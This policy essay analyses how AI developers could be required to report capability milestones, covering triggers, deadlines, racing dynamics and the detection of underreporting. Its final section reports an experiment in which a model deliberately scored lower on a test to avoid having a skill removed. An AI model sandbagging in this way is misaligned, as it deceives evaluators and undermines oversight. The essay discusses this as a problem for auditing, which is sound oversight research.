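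These figures are invented, and different ones could put the triggers in another order. The gaps would shrink if one new model improved everything at once and grow if progress came mostly from better tools and more permissions.

### Combining the triggers

Some researchers doubt that any of this can work for automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Several were sceptical about defining a red line, and one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the fear of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

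The objection is strong against a red line that forces a company to stop, because a badly placed line could halt harmless work or let dangerous work continue. It is weaker against a reporting trigger, because if a company reports that AI leads half its research and nothing dramatic follows, the only harm is some paperwork and perhaps a little needless alarm.

CSET found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. If AI automates more tasks, one side sees acceleration, while the other replies that these were the easy tasks and progress will soon stall. No trigger is likely to settle that dispute in advance. A report should therefore state a fact, such as who approves training runs, and let readers debate what it implies about future progress.

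Chan and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect measures, as do Sarma and colleagues. How a regulator combines them can greatly change when a report is due. In the example, a report would be due in February if any one trigger were enough, in March if two were needed, in April if three were, and in November if all five were.

Requiring a report when any one trigger is met catches more milestones but produces more false alarms. Suppose each of five triggers gives a false alarm in one quarter out of 20, and the errors are independent. At least one trigger would give a false alarm in about 23% of quarters, but two or more would do so in only about 2%. In practice the errors would often coincide, since too little effort to draw out a model's full ability (weak elicitation) could lower both its benchmark score and its time horizon.

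Counting triggers also treats them as interchangeable, which they aren't. For automated research, it would probably be better to require a report when either a company's internal models gain a lead over public models or the company changes how it does its research. The first trigger gives notice when staff get a much stronger model. The second covers cases the first would miss, such as a company that releases its best model and also uses it to automate its research. In the example, these triggers would have produced reports in March and September, when staff first got each new model.

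For the research measure, permissions and computing power are better than the share of work that AI leads, because a company can change that share by relabelling tasks. Keeping people in charge of training runs just to avoid a report would be much more expensive. These measures also can't saturate the way a test does, although the computing share could plateau while the AI doing the work kept improving.

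Benchmarks and perplexity are more useful inside the report than as triggers. The developer's own framework can still supply triggers for weapons and cyberattacks, where its thresholds at least describe a specific harm, provided the company must report whenever it cannot rule that harm out. A regulator would need to revise the numerical triggers regularly, because a twofold lead in time horizon may be rare one year and happen with every new model the next.

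## How soon a report should be due

A company needs to know how long it has to report after a model meets a trigger. American securities law uses two kinds of deadline. A periodic report, such as the quarterly form 10-Q, is due on a fixed schedule. A current report, the form 8-K, is due shortly after any event on a list. Periodic reports give readers a full picture at predictable times, and a company cannot skip one by deciding that nothing important has happened. Current reports arrive while there is still time to react, but they cover only the listed events and can miss important ones that regulators did not anticipate.

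### How the 8-K works

The events that require an 8-K include signing or ending a major contract, completing a large acquisition, going bankrupt, changing auditors and losing a chief executive. The company usually has four business days to file. Most of these events have an obvious date, so there is little dispute about when the four days start.

Cyberattacks are harder to date, and since 2023 they have had their own rule. The four days start when the company judges the incident material, meaning important to investors, rather than when it discovers the attack. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the rule, explains that companies often discover an attack long before they understand how serious it is. They must judge materiality "without unreasonable delay", but discovery, judgment and filing can still be days or weeks apart. A company that lacks some of the required facts still has to file.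 Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* adds that it must amend the filing within four business days of establishing the missing facts.

A company can delay the filing only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. According to Department of Justice (2023) guidance, the Attorney General must act within the same four business days. If the Attorney General refuses or doesn't answer in time, the company must still file by the original deadline, according to an answer from the securities regulator's staff that PwC reproduces. The first delay can last up to 30 days, as EM360Tech notes, and extensions can bring the total to 120.

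### What would carry over to AI milestones

The cyber rule suits AI milestones better than the other 8-K rules do, because a company may see a striking result weeks before it knows what the result means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators have to set up access, find the tools that bring out the model's full ability, run about a thousand attempts and check whether the model cheated. If the four days started when staff first used a model, the company would have to report before such an evaluation had finished. Once the company has reached a conclusion, four days is enough time to write a short notice.

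The drawback is that the company decides when it has reached a conclusion. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment, published the same week, that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If she is right, a four-day deadline would not yet have required Anthropic to report, because the company had not concluded that it had met the threshold.

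Lawmakers could start the reporting period earlier, when a company reasonably believes its model has reached the milestone, as Moran's bill does. They could also set a deadline for making that judgment, such as 30 days after most research staff get access to the model.

The national security delay should carry over only for public disclosure, since there is little reason to delay a confidential report to a regulator. Even then, officials might use it much more often than they do for cyberattacks. Almost any milestone in hacking or automated research has some bearing on national security, and the administration spent the summer of 2026 deciding who could use new models. If officials routinely granted the full 120 days, the public would in practice wait about four months for these disclosures. Requiring the regulator to publish the number of delays in force would at least show whether this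 was happening.

Investors can also act on an 8-K the same morning by selling their shares. Most readers of a milestone report could not respond so quickly, which weakens the case for copying the four-day limit exactly.

### Time limits in AI law

Existing AI laws set short reporting deadlines, but mostly for harm that has already happened. The table lists the incident deadlines that CSIS compares, along with the EU's rule on large models and Moran's proposal.

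| Rule | What the company must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
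| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model that meets the computing threshold, or will meet it | 2 weeks |
| Moran's bill (not law) | A listed incident or dangerous capability | 7 days |

The EU Code gives companies twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. This makes sense if reports are meant to help others protect themselves, since a breach may still be spreading. The 24-hour limits in the American laws follow the same logic. By that standard, a new hacking ability should be reported sooner than automated research, because defenders can start work the day they hear about it.

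Article 52 of the AI Act is the closest existing rule to a milestone reporting requirement. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's condition for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Companies plan their computing power well in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will pass this threshold. The notice can then be due months before release. It is less certain how far the duty applies to models that a company never intends to market.

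Regulators learn from this notice that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. If the company later used reinforcement learning to turn the model into an excellent researcher, regulators would not learn that from the original notice. A milestone law could still copy one useful feature, which is that the reporting period can start when a company knows it *will* meet the condition. Anthropic's current policy is already similar. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress.

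### Greenblatt's case for quarterly reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, would rather have companies report every quarter, though he accepts that a model's release is a convenient time to require a report. Companies are usually in a great hurry to release, and the process is already complicated. If a launch has to wait for a report, staff will be under pressure to finish it on time, even if it is poor. Safety researchers would also spend their time less efficiently.

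He also thinks release is the wrong moment because most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By launch day, staff have very likely been using the model for some time, and someone could already have stolen it. Tying safety duties to release could mislead people into thinking a model is harmless until customers get it. It also makes it awkward to ask about models a company never releases. That problem matters most when those models are far ahead of the public ones.

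No launch would depend on a quarterly report, so companies would have less reason to rush the report. Greenblatt prefers this schedule but would also accept a report within about a month of each release. He would also extend reporting to unreleased models. The next quarterly report might have to cover a model that a company had used internally for longer than a set period, if it was appreciably more capable than the company's public models. To reduce the burden, this requirement could apply only above a certain level of capability.

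Companies could also wait before publishing. Greenblatt would probably accept a delay of a few months, as long as AI development had not become dramatically faster. The delay would give a company time to work out what to disclose and make the report less likely to reveal a forthcoming product.

Greenblatt considered two faster options. Requiring a report before staff start using a model would create even more of a rush, and companies would resist it. The rules would also become more complicated as training and internal use became harder to separate. The other option, a report soon after a model crosses a risk threshold, is roughly what a milestone law would require. He thinks this would not be enough on its own, because companies' thresholds are too coarse and good ones are hard to choose in advance.

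Under a quarterly schedule, some models will do risky work before anyone outside the company reads about them. Greenblatt answers that a report on one model is also evidence about the next, as long as progress is gradual and the company's safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards would be good enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. He says this margin would not be feasible if AI greatly accelerated research, and reports would then have to be more frequent.

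That exception may already apply, given the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. Suppose a model reaches a milestone just after a quarter closes, and the company reports it three months later and takes another three months to publish. In those six months, the company makes about as much progress as it would have made in a year at the earlier pace, or in 8 to 18 months across METR's plausible range. Greenblatt's example of an internal model far too advanced to leave undisclosed is a model that is more than a year ahead at the 2025 pace. The slowest version of his schedule could therefore allow the kind of gap he wants to prevent, though a quarterly report without the extra delay would not.

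### What each deadline would cost

Suppose a company concludes on Thursday, April 1, 2027, that an unreleased model has reached a milestone. This is the worst date for a quarterly rule, because the first quarter closed the day before.

A four-business-day limit would expire on April 7, and a 15-day limit on April 16. Under a rule tied to release, the delay depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) uses a chart from METR's assessment to compare Anthropic's models on a version of Epoch AI's capability index. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of the best public one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend on the same chart at 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about 63 days of progress (5 ÷ 29 × 365), so the public would learn of the milestone around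 June 3.

A report on the second quarter could be due on the quarter's last day, June 30. If the company had 40 days to prepare it, as large listed companies do for the 10-Q, it would be due on August 9.

The company's newest models would keep improving in the meantime. One measure of this is METR's time horizon, here at a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, then after *d* days it has grown by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table uses 89 days and, because the January figure may be out of date, a rate twice as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the November METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

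| Rule | Audience learns by | Days after April 1 | Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Growth if it doubles every 44.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four business days | April 7 | 6 | 1.05x | 1.10x |
| Fifteen days | April 16 | 15 | 1.12x | 1.26x |
| Tied to release | About June 3 | 63 | 1.63x | 2.67x |
| Quarterly, due as the quarter closes | June 30 | 90 | 2.02x | 4.06x |
| Quarterly, with 40 days to prepare | August 9 | 130 | 2.75x | 7.58x |

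Setting the deadline at 15 days instead of four business days would lose little, but a delay of months would lose much more. By August 9, people would be reading about a model from April while the company's newest model could handle tasks almost three times as long, or more than seven times as long at the faster rate.

The quarterly figures are the worst case. A milestone reached at a random time would come, on average, about 45 days before the quarter closes, and the horizon would grow 1.42x in that time at the slower rate. But the company has some control over the timing. If it had reached its conclusion on March 31, the report would have been due that day, or on May 10 with 40 days to prepare. Waiting until April 1 to decide would have delayed the report by three months.

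The release-tied figure is an average for one company. dprkay found that Anthropic's internal model was only about three weeks ahead on two dates when the company had both a new internal model and a new public one. If the deadline were tied to release, a company that never released its model would never have to report.

The growth figures are also uncertain, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as useful. The doubling time is fairly robust, however. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change either way would put the 90-day growth between about 1.9x and 2.2x. The horizons were much less certain, but the table doesn't use them.

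More seriously, benchmark tasks may not resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied horizons 33 and 41 times as long as those the two companies observed in real work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend would predict. If the doubling time for real research were 180 days, for example, the horizon would grow only 1.41x during a 90-day wait, and Greenblatt's schedule would look more reasonable.

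### The case for days

A report due within days is most valuable if someone can act on it before the company's next step. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one, according to *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first. If it started on April 1, a notice on April 7 would leave officials 54 to 84 days to examine the model before the company could use it to help build a successor. A quarterly report would arrive on the last day of a 90-day wait at the earliest.

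Patel, a podcaster, wants companies to release a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Brinton would likewise let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Under either rule, outsiders could test a model before it contributed to the next one, so the reporting deadline would matter much less. Without such a rule, outsiders may have no warning other than a prompt report.

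Greenblatt's argument for quarterly reports also depends on companies being able to judge risk several months ahead. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over months. If so, a reassuring report on the last model is weaker evidence about the next one than Greenblatt's approach needs. Cotra's reading of METR's assessment adds to the urgency, since she estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress may require AI to make researchers about ten times as fast, and that progress could accelerate further as each model helps to build the next.

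His warning about rushed work is a good reason not to demand a full safety report in four days. It applies less to a short notice of which milestone the model has reached, when the company concluded this and whether staff are already using the model. Such a notice wouldn't delay a launch, and the company could amend it later. The test results and the safety case could follow in the next quarterly report. ARI's plan similarly combines quarterly filings with four-day notices.

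The best rule would probably combine that short notice with a requirement that the company reach a conclusion within 30 days of research staff getting the model. Thirty days would leave time for the kind of evaluation METR runs, and for a repeat if the result was unclear. If the company used all 30 days, the notice would arrive after about 36 days, when the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.32 at the slower rate and 1.75 at the faster one.

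The quarterly part of the schedule would need to change if research kept accelerating. If the horizon doubled every 22 days, it would grow about 17-fold in 90 days but only 1.2-fold in the six days before a four-day notice.

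## Whether announcing a milestone speeds up rivals

A report that reaches the public within days also reaches every competitor. If competitors respond by moving faster, everyone else gets less of the time the report was meant to give them. How much less depends on what rivals learn from it and whether they could go any faster than they already do.

### Four ways the news could help a rival

Even a bare announcement helps rivals by showing them that the milestone can be reached. This helps most when a rival had doubted the goal and has people or computing power to redirect towards it. Some people who follow the industry think that knowing something is possible is usually most of what a rival needs to copy it, but that seems too strong for automated AI research, because the leading companies already believe it is possible and are working on it. They would learn that someone had succeeded with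 roughly today's chips, but not what to do in response.

Hints about which research direction works are more useful to rivals. A bare statement that a milestone was reached contains almost none, but the supporting figures might. In the earlier example of a developer with five possible reporting dates, staff got a model in September with double the time horizon of its predecessor and the same perplexity. Anyone who read both figures could infer that the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than a better base model. This is a good reason to send such figures to a regulator and publish only the milestone.

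An announcement could also help rivals raise money. Investors don't need to know how a milestone was reached, so a statement that it was reached would be enough, especially if an official body had confirmed it. But the money could go to the company that reached the milestone first, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Finally, even a bare statement that a developer had reached a milestone could also alarm governments, which might fund their own projects or relax the rules for companies that are behind. Supporters of disclosure want some political alarm at home, but a public report that alarmed Congress would probably alarm the Chinese government too.

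### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo no longer fears that announcing AGI milestones would intensify the race, because he expects rivals to go about as fast as they can anyway. In the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, he also predicts that the Chinese government will find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. Most of what China could learn from a published safety case would therefore be things its spies already knew or things that wouldn't help it go faster. He thinks company leaders and White House officials are especially likely to exaggerate the risk of speeding up rivals.

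His analogy is the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The espionage is well documented. The Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test* describes how Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, each unaware of the other, gave the Soviets plans for the bomb. The claim about Congress is nearly right, since most members knew nothing, although officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944.

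The same history also counts against Kokotajlo. Stalin's spies had reported on the bomb for years, but he didn't make building one a top priority until August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria. The comparison is loose, because the end of the war had freed up resources and a destroyed city is far more alarming than a report. Still, a government can evidently know about a rival's project for years without racing as hard as it can.

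*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. That could hardly be true if the opponents were already developing AI as fast as they could.

Kokotajlo's claim is also weaker for companies than it was when he published it in April 2025. Since then, OpenAI has paused much of its model development for two weeks and cancelled a launch, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the employees' letter on pacing the frontier. A company that is holding back can speed up again, and even a company that is spending all its money could go faster if an announcement helped it raise more.

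### How much American companies would learn

A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay argued that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from disclosure than China would. The reader expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed up competitors a great deal by showing them the right research direction, helping them justify and secure very large investments, and allowing distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

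Another reader answered that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that the question for a rule covering every company is whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic competitors were further behind. If so, lawmakers would have to weigh that against the benefits of informing more people.

The first reader was sympathetic but thought sharing might either speed up the whole field or slow it down by making secret methods less worth paying for. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones. But careful companies may also guard their secrets best, in which case a transparency rule would make them reveal the most. The reader also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall.

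They were discussing Kokotajlo's whole package, including outside access to internal models. A milestone report gives rivals much less, because they can't distil a model they can't use and a bare statement reveals little about methods. A short public notice would still affect investment, and this seems to be the most serious part of the objection to it.

The news could also save a close rival only a limited amount of time in reaching the same milestone. Suppose a rival is 60 days behind, at the upper end of the AI Futures Project's estimate for the top American companies, and reads the report 36 days after the leader's staff got their model. It would have reached the milestone 24 days later anyway, so it can gain at most 24 days. A company far behind could gain more, though it probably has less computing power to exploit the news. Extra investment could keep a rival moving faster even after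 it caught up.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a model in which more information can make a race more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in this model, companies choose once and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. Each company has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster.

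Suppose two companies each have a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and each considers the other's victory no better than a disaster. Their best strategies then depend on what they know.

| What each company knows | Safety level the winner chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
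| Both capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

Real companies know a lot about their own models, so a milestone report moves them from the second row towards the third. The average risk rises from 33% to 42%, but the effect in a particular race depends on how close it is. Take a leader with a capability of 1.4. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.7, and the risk is 30%. If it learns that its rival is at 1.0, its lead is only 0.4, so it cuts its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which doubles the risk to 60%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.2, it can choose full safety and still win.

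Because the top companies are so close together, this model counts against disclosure. But it leaves out most of the benefits supporters hope for, such as governments reading the reports, outside researchers finding flaws, and companies agreeing to slow down. It also leaves out some of the harm, because companies in the model can't respond to the news by raising money and improving their capability.

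### A warning that a rival also reads

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models something closer to a milestone report. A company has proof that its technology is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. Defenders use the warning to make an accident less likely, but a rival sees it as a sign that the company has made progress. The rival then decides whether to speed up, for example by bringing forward a training run. It has also learned that the technology is dangerous, which gives it a reason not to hurry.

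In Ding's numerical example, 70% of such findings come from companies that have made a major advance. The rival gains from speeding up if it is more than 60% sure that the company has made one. Defences lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4.

When warnings are voluntary, advanced companies stay quiet more often because they have more to lose if a rival catches up, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress. With a moderate reward for reporting, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings, which adds about 2.4 points to the risk on average. Each warning still lowers the risk by about 0.6 points overall.

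A mandate removes this selection. If companies must publish every finding, the rival can be 70% sure after each one, so it always speeds up. By Ding's numbers, each published report would then raise the risk of an accident by 1 point. A confidential report that never leaked would be safer, even though it would reach fewer defenders and cut the risk by only 2 points.

These numbers are invented. If defences cut the risk by 5 points, publishing would help even if rivals always sped up. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals have no speed in reserve, publishing would do no harm in this model. The unfavourable case is more plausible for automated research than for hacking, because automated research gives the public little to defend against directly. A rival would also learn of the company's progress directly from a milestone report, whereas Ding's rival has to infer it. But Ding notes that the news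 would discourage the rival if the company's lead looked impossible to overcome.

### When transparency helps companies hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that might slow down together. They call Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model static because its companies choose only once. They also cite later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

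Safety research advances steadily, more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. If two rival companies both keep to the pace of safety research, neither risks a disaster. But each can see the other's new models only after a delay, so one could secretly race ahead. If safety research advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for 180 days, the company that races gains a lead of 90 days of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. A delay of 36 days would reduce that lead to 18 days.

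If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race even when rivals learn of each other's progress with little delay. If the risk is high enough, they can hold back regardless of the delay. At intermediate risk, they can both hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They probably understate the danger of long delays, because hidden models in their framework don't speed up research.

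Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging. It examines when two companies would stop developing a technology that could ruin them both, and finds that faster news isn't always better. Each company would like the other to stop first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that with faster news, a company loses less by waiting to check that the other has really stopped.

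The outcome depends on trust, meaning how confident each company is that its rival is rational and would stop in return. With low trust, both race until disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, either outcome is possible, and news that travels somewhat faster can destroy an agreement to stop early, even though news that travels faster still would restore it.

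Both papers are about whether a company can see that its rival has slowed down, but a milestone report usually shows that the rival has advanced. Regular reports on every important internal model would be more useful for mutual restraint, because they would also show when a rival had made no major advance. A milestone rule could partly do the same if companies trusted it enough to treat the absence of a report as evidence that a rival had made no major advance.

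### Sharing the model as well as the news

After an announcement, rivals know that a company has a better research tool, but only that company can use it. A proposal called internal model transparency would remove that advantage by requiring a company to offer a model to researchers at other companies once it starts using the model internally.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and wants to use it to build a better scientific model than Google DeepMind's. Under this rule, Google DeepMind could use the same coding model with its own scientific data. Anthropic would gain less of an advantage over its competitors from automating its research, and each company would have some reason to let the others pay for the next coding model.

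Even according to the proposal, requiring companies to give rivals access to their coding models would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. Good coding models also earn a lot of money, so companies would keep building them. Regulators would have to stop companies from offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price. Required access could plausibly weaken the incentive for automated research, but that argument doesn't apply to an announcement alone, which shows rivals how valuable the tool is without giving them access to it.

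### A rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem

The clearest documented case of a company reacting to news of a rival's progress began with a false rumour. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on September 1, 2026, OpenAI researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The company then used agents running a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down.

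The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars" and quotes Sam Altman explaining, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had therefore spent millions of dollars trying to match a result that its rivals didn't have. A mistaken or exaggerated milestone report could have the same effect on rivals as a true one.

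OpenAI credits both the rumour and a jump in the performance of its new model, which had been in training since August 28, so it might soon have tried these problems anyway. How much OpenAI knew is also disputed. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had pursued a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If OpenAI's account is right, news without details was enough, but if Buckmaster's suspicion is right, a hint about the direction also helped.

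OpenAI could act on the rumour within hours because it already had a suitable model and only had to choose a new target. A rival that heard about an automated researcher would still have to build one. The case shows that a company will redirect large resources on very little information. It does not show that such information would help a company reach a milestone sooner when its researchers were already working towards it.

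### Reasoning models in 2024

Rivals also moved quickly after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, and Google released an experimental one after 98 days. DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, 130 days after o1-preview.

When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed much more than the milestone itself. It hid the model's full reasoning but explained that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to think. Customers could use o1-preview the same day. Rivals therefore got proof that such a model was possible, a research direction and a product to study all at once. Press reports had also described the project two months earlier. The release dates don't show when DeepSeek or Google started work. DeepSeek's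 release came only 69 days after the announcement, so it may well have started before then.

Announcement dates alone are weak evidence that one developer sped up another. Google DeepMind announced its gold-level result on the mathematical olympiad two days after OpenAI did, but it had clearly started building its model before OpenAI's announcement.

The evidence on Claude Mythos is also inconclusive. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of it "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. But OpenAI had started the programme in February, before the announcement, and giving defenders better tools is not the same as racing. Ding finds that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

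### Separating the news from the product

The best natural test is a case where a company announces a model well before anyone else can use it, as OpenAI did with o3. For about four months, rivals knew about o3 but couldn't test it or train on its outputs. If they changed their plans soon after the announcement, the news was probably the cause, while changes that came only after the release were more likely a response to the product.

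To tell whether an announcement sped up rivals, researchers would need the rivals' internal records. These would have to show when a company moved staff and computing power to a project or brought forward a training run, and what it had planned before the announcement. Ding recommends comparing companies' actions with their earlier schedules in this way, and separating faster development from purely defensive steps. A regulator could collect the records in confidence after each milestone report, covering, for instance, the 60 days before and after it. Companies would have to keep these records routinely, because a company that opposed disclosure could otherwise exaggerate its reaction afterwards.

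A regulator that received every report in confidence could test whether announcements speed up rivals by publishing some reports immediately and others after 60 days, chosen at random, and comparing what rivals did during those 60 days. It could exempt from the delay any report of a danger that the public needed to know about at once. With only eight reports, four in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect, and leaks would make even that harder to detect.

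## Whether underreporting would be detected

Under most of these proposals, a developer tests its own model, decides what the result means and reports it. When Ball and Kokotajlo presented their plan on The Cognitive Revolution, the host, Nathan Labenz, liked it but doubted that companies would consistently follow such rules in good faith. He wanted the law to require outside testing as well.

Underreporting is the failure to report a milestone that a model has reached. Developers may underreport by lying, testing carelessly, or interpreting the rule in their own favor. The last two are probably more common than lying and are certainly harder to punish.

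### How a company can miss a milestone

If the deadline runs from the date of a finding, a company can delay its report by delaying the test. It could also test a model in March, report the result accurately, and never repeat the test on the much better version that all its staff have switched to by May.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the company runs the right test on the right model but gives the model poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing time. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 illustrate how far two honest results can differ.

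Companies can also spread a capability over several models. One might propose experiments, a second write the code and a third check the results. None of them alone would cross a threshold for automated research, even if together they did most of the research. A rule about what a single model can do would not cover this, so lawmakers should probably apply the rule to systems of models.

The model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50% on a test. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when it had reason to do well. A company with such a model could file a false report without knowing it.

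Intent is hard to prove in most of these cases. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts any statement that a company made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that tested badly but in good faith would have a decent defence.

### What employees could reveal

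Employees use the model every day, so they are the most likely to know that a report is wrong. SB 53 bars developers from punishing some of them, whom it calls "covered employees", for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that unlawful retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

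The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude most of the engineers who would notice a model doing their jobs. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the definition of covered employees. These protections also don't extend to disclosures to journalists, who broke the news of both Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra.

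SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But an engineer who revealed a secret superhuman coder today would usually have no violation to report, since no statute requires the company to announce such a system. Similarly, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the employees who signed the 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not illegal. A duty to report milestones would make it illegal to conceal them, and would therefore extend whistleblower protection even without a whistleblower provision.

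Federal protection for AI employees was still only proposed in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden the pending bills. They recall that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He kept the equity after the press covered the story, but few employees would take that risk.

Even with perfect whistleblower protection, insiders could report only what they had noticed. Protection would work well against deliberate concealment, but badly when staff had missed a capability because their elicitation was weak or the model was sandbagging. It would also become less effective as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would know what the best model could do.

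### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AAL-1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing and AAL-4 is "treaty-grade". As Bodkin and colleagues describe the scheme, auditors at AAL-2 and above would stay for months and could interview staff about how the company's processes work in practice.

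*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with audits that also cover internal deployment. An AAL-1 auditor could catch weak elicitation in a model the company handed over, but might never hear of a model the company did not mention. AAL-2 auditors who stayed for months and talked to staff would have a good chance of learning that a test was late or that everyone had moved on to a newer version. A company that coached its staff and hid its records could probably still fool them, so AAL-2 is better suited to detecting careless underreporting than fraud.

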